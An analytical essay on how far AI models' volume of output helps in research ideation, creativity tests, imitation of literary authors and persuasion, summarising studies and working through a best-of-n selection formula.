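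The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether greater intelligence changes the experiments. Kelly's argument implies that a project needs roughly the same experiments whoever is thinking about them, which leads to the middle column. Amodei assumes that a much better scientist would choose better drugs, learn more from each test and invent tools that make some tests unnecessary. Speed matters little in either case. The success rate of AI-chosen drugs in trials would be good evidence, but completing many such trials takes years.

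More programmes could also run at once. AI can supply as many planners as a company can afford to run, but it can't yet supply the laboratories. People still do all the laboratory work in Anthropic's enzyme research, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, although The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can direct laboratory robots with little human help. Robots can work through the night and handle more samples, which would raise N, but the cells in those samples would still take as long to divide.

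## Research ideas and fiction: many drafts and the choice among them

A proof checker can reject thousands of failed proofs with very little computation, but research ideas and short stories have no comparable check. A model can write either in seconds, and then somebody has to judge the drafts. The value of having more drafts depends on how much they differ and how well the judge can tell them apart.

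### Four thousand ideas on each topic

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a model's research ideas with those of specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Of the 104 researchers, 49 wrote an idea each, 79 reviewed ideas, and 24 did both. Every idea was for a new way to instruct a language model, on topics such as safety or factual accuracy. A model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers couldn't guess its origin from the wording.

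Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics and then picked the best by comparing proposals in pairs. Reviewers gave its chosen ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and human researchers' ideas 4.8. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the 49 researchers were doctoral students, and 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the 49 ranked their submitted idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The model therefore beat the ordinary ideas of competent researchers on novelty, which is much easier than beating the best ideas of top experts.

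Of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic, only about 200 remained after Si and colleagues removed duplicates, which they defined as ideas too close to an earlier one on a standard measure of similarity. The prompt had included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model generated more, so another 4,000 would have added few.

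Judging was also unreliable. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, and the groups agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best automated judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time, although the same model had picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of another weakness in automated judges, that model-written reviews focus on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do.

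### What happened when people carried the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

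| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas dropped more in score than the human ideas on every measure, and these differences were statistically significant. The human ideas ended with slightly higher scores, but with only 19 human and 24 model ideas, that lead could be due to chance. A small part of the model's drop may also be due to chance, because its 24 ideas had scored 5.4 overall beforehand, somewhat above the average for the model's ideas in the first study. A second set of reviewers would probably have scored them a little lower anyway.

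The fall seems to have happened mainly because the first reviewers had to imagine the results. Several wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments worked, and often they didn't. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which almost nobody had mentioned before. Poor engineering doesn't explain the fall, because reviewers rated code quality equally for both groups. Some of the model's plans were also impractical. One called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and six proposed hiring people to assess the results. The researchers used automated assessment for those six instead, to save time and money, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusion.

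### Choosing the best of n drafts

A simple calculation shows how the judge and the variety of the drafts limit what volume can add. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the judge's score for each draft is its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation τ. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, it will on average be better than a typical draft by

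m(n) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

Here m(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n drafts lies above the average: about 2.5 for 100 drafts, 2.7 for 200 and 3.6 for 4,000. With a perfect judge, τ = 0 and the gain is m(n) × σ. Drafts that resemble one another tend to share strengths and faults, which makes σ smaller.

With 100 drafts, the gain in points is:

| | Perfect judge | Judge with errors of 10 points |
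|---|---|---|
| Varied drafts (σ = 10) | 25 | 18 |
| Similar drafts (σ = 5) | 13 | 6 |

A judge whose errors are as large as the differences in quality between drafts still keeps about 70% of the gain from varied drafts. If the drafts are so similar that the same errors are twice as large as the differences, less than a quarter of the original 25-point gain remains.

More drafts hardly compensate for the judge's errors. In the worst case in the table, going from 100 drafts to 4,000 raises the gain from about 6 points to 8, while halving the judge's errors with 100 drafts raises it to 9. Exact repetition does limited harm for the same reason. 200 distinct drafts give about three quarters of the gain that 4,000 would.

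The judges of research ideas were probably much worse than the one in the table. The factor σ / √(σ² + τ²) is the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality, and it is 0.71 when the judge's errors are as large as the differences in quality between drafts. In the follow-up, the correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. At 0.16, the draft a judge picked from 100 varied ones would be only 4 points better than a typical one. These correlations somewhat understate the judges' ability, because the later scores also contain errors. With so few ideas, the true correlation for the model's could be as high as 0.3, but the gain would still be only 7 or 8 points.

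The formula also assumes the errors are random. A judge who consistently overrates one feature will pick drafts that have a lot of it, and having more drafts makes it more likely that one has an extreme amount. Reviewers were excited by one of the model's ideas partly because it included an analysis with native speakers of many languages, which the researcher later replaced. Across the model's 24 ideas, higher excitement beforehand correlated with lower excitement afterwards (−0.32), although that is too few ideas to establish a pattern.

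### Word lists and the most creative tenth

Psychologists often measure creativity by how far apart a person's ideas are. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list by how rarely the words occur in similar contexts. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but the average score of the top half of people was higher than any model's.

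A model can score below the average of the top half of people and still score above the median person. On a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth at about the 96th. GPT-4, with its output set to be more random than usual, scored higher than 72% of people but below the top half's average.

The models' lists also show the repetition that limited the research ideas. GPT-4 Turbo used the word *ocean* in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 used *microscope* in 70%. People's most common word, *car*, appeared in 1.4% of theirs. People take about two minutes over the task, according to *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*. A model writing 100 tokens a second could produce several hundred lists in that time, but if it used *ocean* as often as GPT-4 Turbo did, nearly all of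 them would contain the word. So although one list from a model can look more creative than a typical person's, a thousand lists from the model contain far less variety than lists from a thousand people.

Language models' divergent creativity improves only slowly with size. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 1.5 points on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people, and the gains shrank as models grew. The same happened when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films.

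A high score on these tests doesn't mean the ideas are good. Making a model's output more random raises its score on the word task, and ten nouns picked at random from a dictionary would probably score well too. The test measures the variety that selection needs, but gives little indication of whether any of the material is worth selecting.

Variety matters for groups of writers as well. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024), some people received story ideas from a language model before writing a short story. Readers found their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But their stories were also more alike than those written unaided. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review of research on AI at work, describes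 AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser.

Whether readers gain depends on how they choose what to read. In an invented example, help from a model raises the average story from 50 points to 55 but lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 7. A reader who picks a story at random gains five points, but one who finds the best of 100 loses two or three, because the best unaided story averages 75 points and the best assisted one about 73. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were in content, and greater similarity may not narrow the range of quality as much as this example assumes.

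### Imitations of fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Each received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The writers had no time limit. Readers then compared a human and a machine passage without knowing which was which.

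In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only the written instructions. For the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works.

| Share preferring the machine's passage | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, on quality | 27% | 58% |
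| Trained writers, on style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, on quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, on style | 51% | 80% |

(The first column comes from converting the study's odds ratios in the way that reproduces its published percentages for fine-tuning.)

Neither the number of drafts nor the amount of training text explains the reversal among trained writers. Each fine-tuned model contributed one passage, which nobody had picked from several drafts, and the imitations were no better for authors with more books to train on. Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained readers dislike, such as clichés. A leading program for detecting machine-written text caught 97% of the passages from the first round and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

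The machines' output has an obvious advantage in cost. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include turning the model's text into a publishable book, which may be most of the work. The models date from 2024, and Chakrabarty and colleagues thought they couldn't yet keep a long narrative coherent on their own. Newer models may do better.

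The writers were also promising rather than pre-eminent, though several have since won major fellowships or book contracts. Readers judging style saw the original author's version of the passage, but they chose only between two imitations. The study therefore shows that a model can beat well-trained writers at imitating a great author over a page, but not that it can write as well as that author.

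### Out-arguing debate champions

Persuasion has a clearer measure of success than fiction, since an experimenter can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with a model or a person, usually for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved it 4.6 points more. No individual persuader in the first two experiments was reliably better than the models.

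Speed was a large part of the difference. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The models replied in under a second with 294 words, which take a person more than a minute to read. People therefore spent much of the conversation waiting when they talked to a debater and reading when they talked to a model.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the models to the debaters' pace and shortening their replies. The models then did no better than debaters who had practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool based on the AI that beat them. At full speed, the models beat the same debaters by about four points. The slowed models made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all the groups of people and models, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and the models had no significant advantage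 once the analysis controlled for it. Earlier research, summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), also found that factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a larger model.

So the volume of facts explains much of the advantage, but probably not all of what makes someone persuasive. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made about four or five afterwards. They were still as persuasive as the slowed models, which made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive or they had other skills that compensated. The experiment changed the length and speed of the replies along with the number of claims, so it can't show that the claims themselves were responsible.

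People who talked to a model also gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked to professional fundraisers, by about 15 pence on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policy questions again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and the debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited. Champions who train to speak before an audience might do better in person.

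### What readers' preference measures

In the persuasion experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart. Persuasiveness is therefore a poor measure of an argument's quality. Readers' preference has a similar weakness as a measure of fiction, though it is harder to say what the correct judgement would be.

General readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues hardly agreed about quality. Their agreement on the first round of passages was 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while the trained writers reached 0.41. An average over hundreds of readers can be reliable even if individuals disagree, and a publisher who wants to know what will sell has good reason to use it. But the average measures how widely a passage pleases, so a book that most readers abandon and a few consider the best they have ever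 read would score poorly.

The trained writers also preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to their peers', so the results can't easily be dismissed as popular taste. The stronger objection is that the task didn't involve deciding what happens, sustaining it over hundreds of pages or finding a way of writing that suits it, all of which a novelist has to do. The experiment took its content from an existing passage and its style from an existing author. A model fine-tuned on Han Kang's novels can imitate her because she had already written them. People learn from earlier writers too, so this doesn't prove that a model couldn't develop its own style, but the experiment didn't test whether it could.

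In a fairer test, models and leading novelists would write whole books with no author to imitate, and the books would be judged by whether people still read them and other writers still borrow from them decades later. That would take too long to guide the choice among drafts, and even a first reading is slow. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model can write a 90,000-word novel in 20 minutes, but a person needs nearly six hours to read it. Reading 1,000 such drafts once would take one person almost three working years, and if readers agree as little about novels as they did about those passages, each draft would need many readers.
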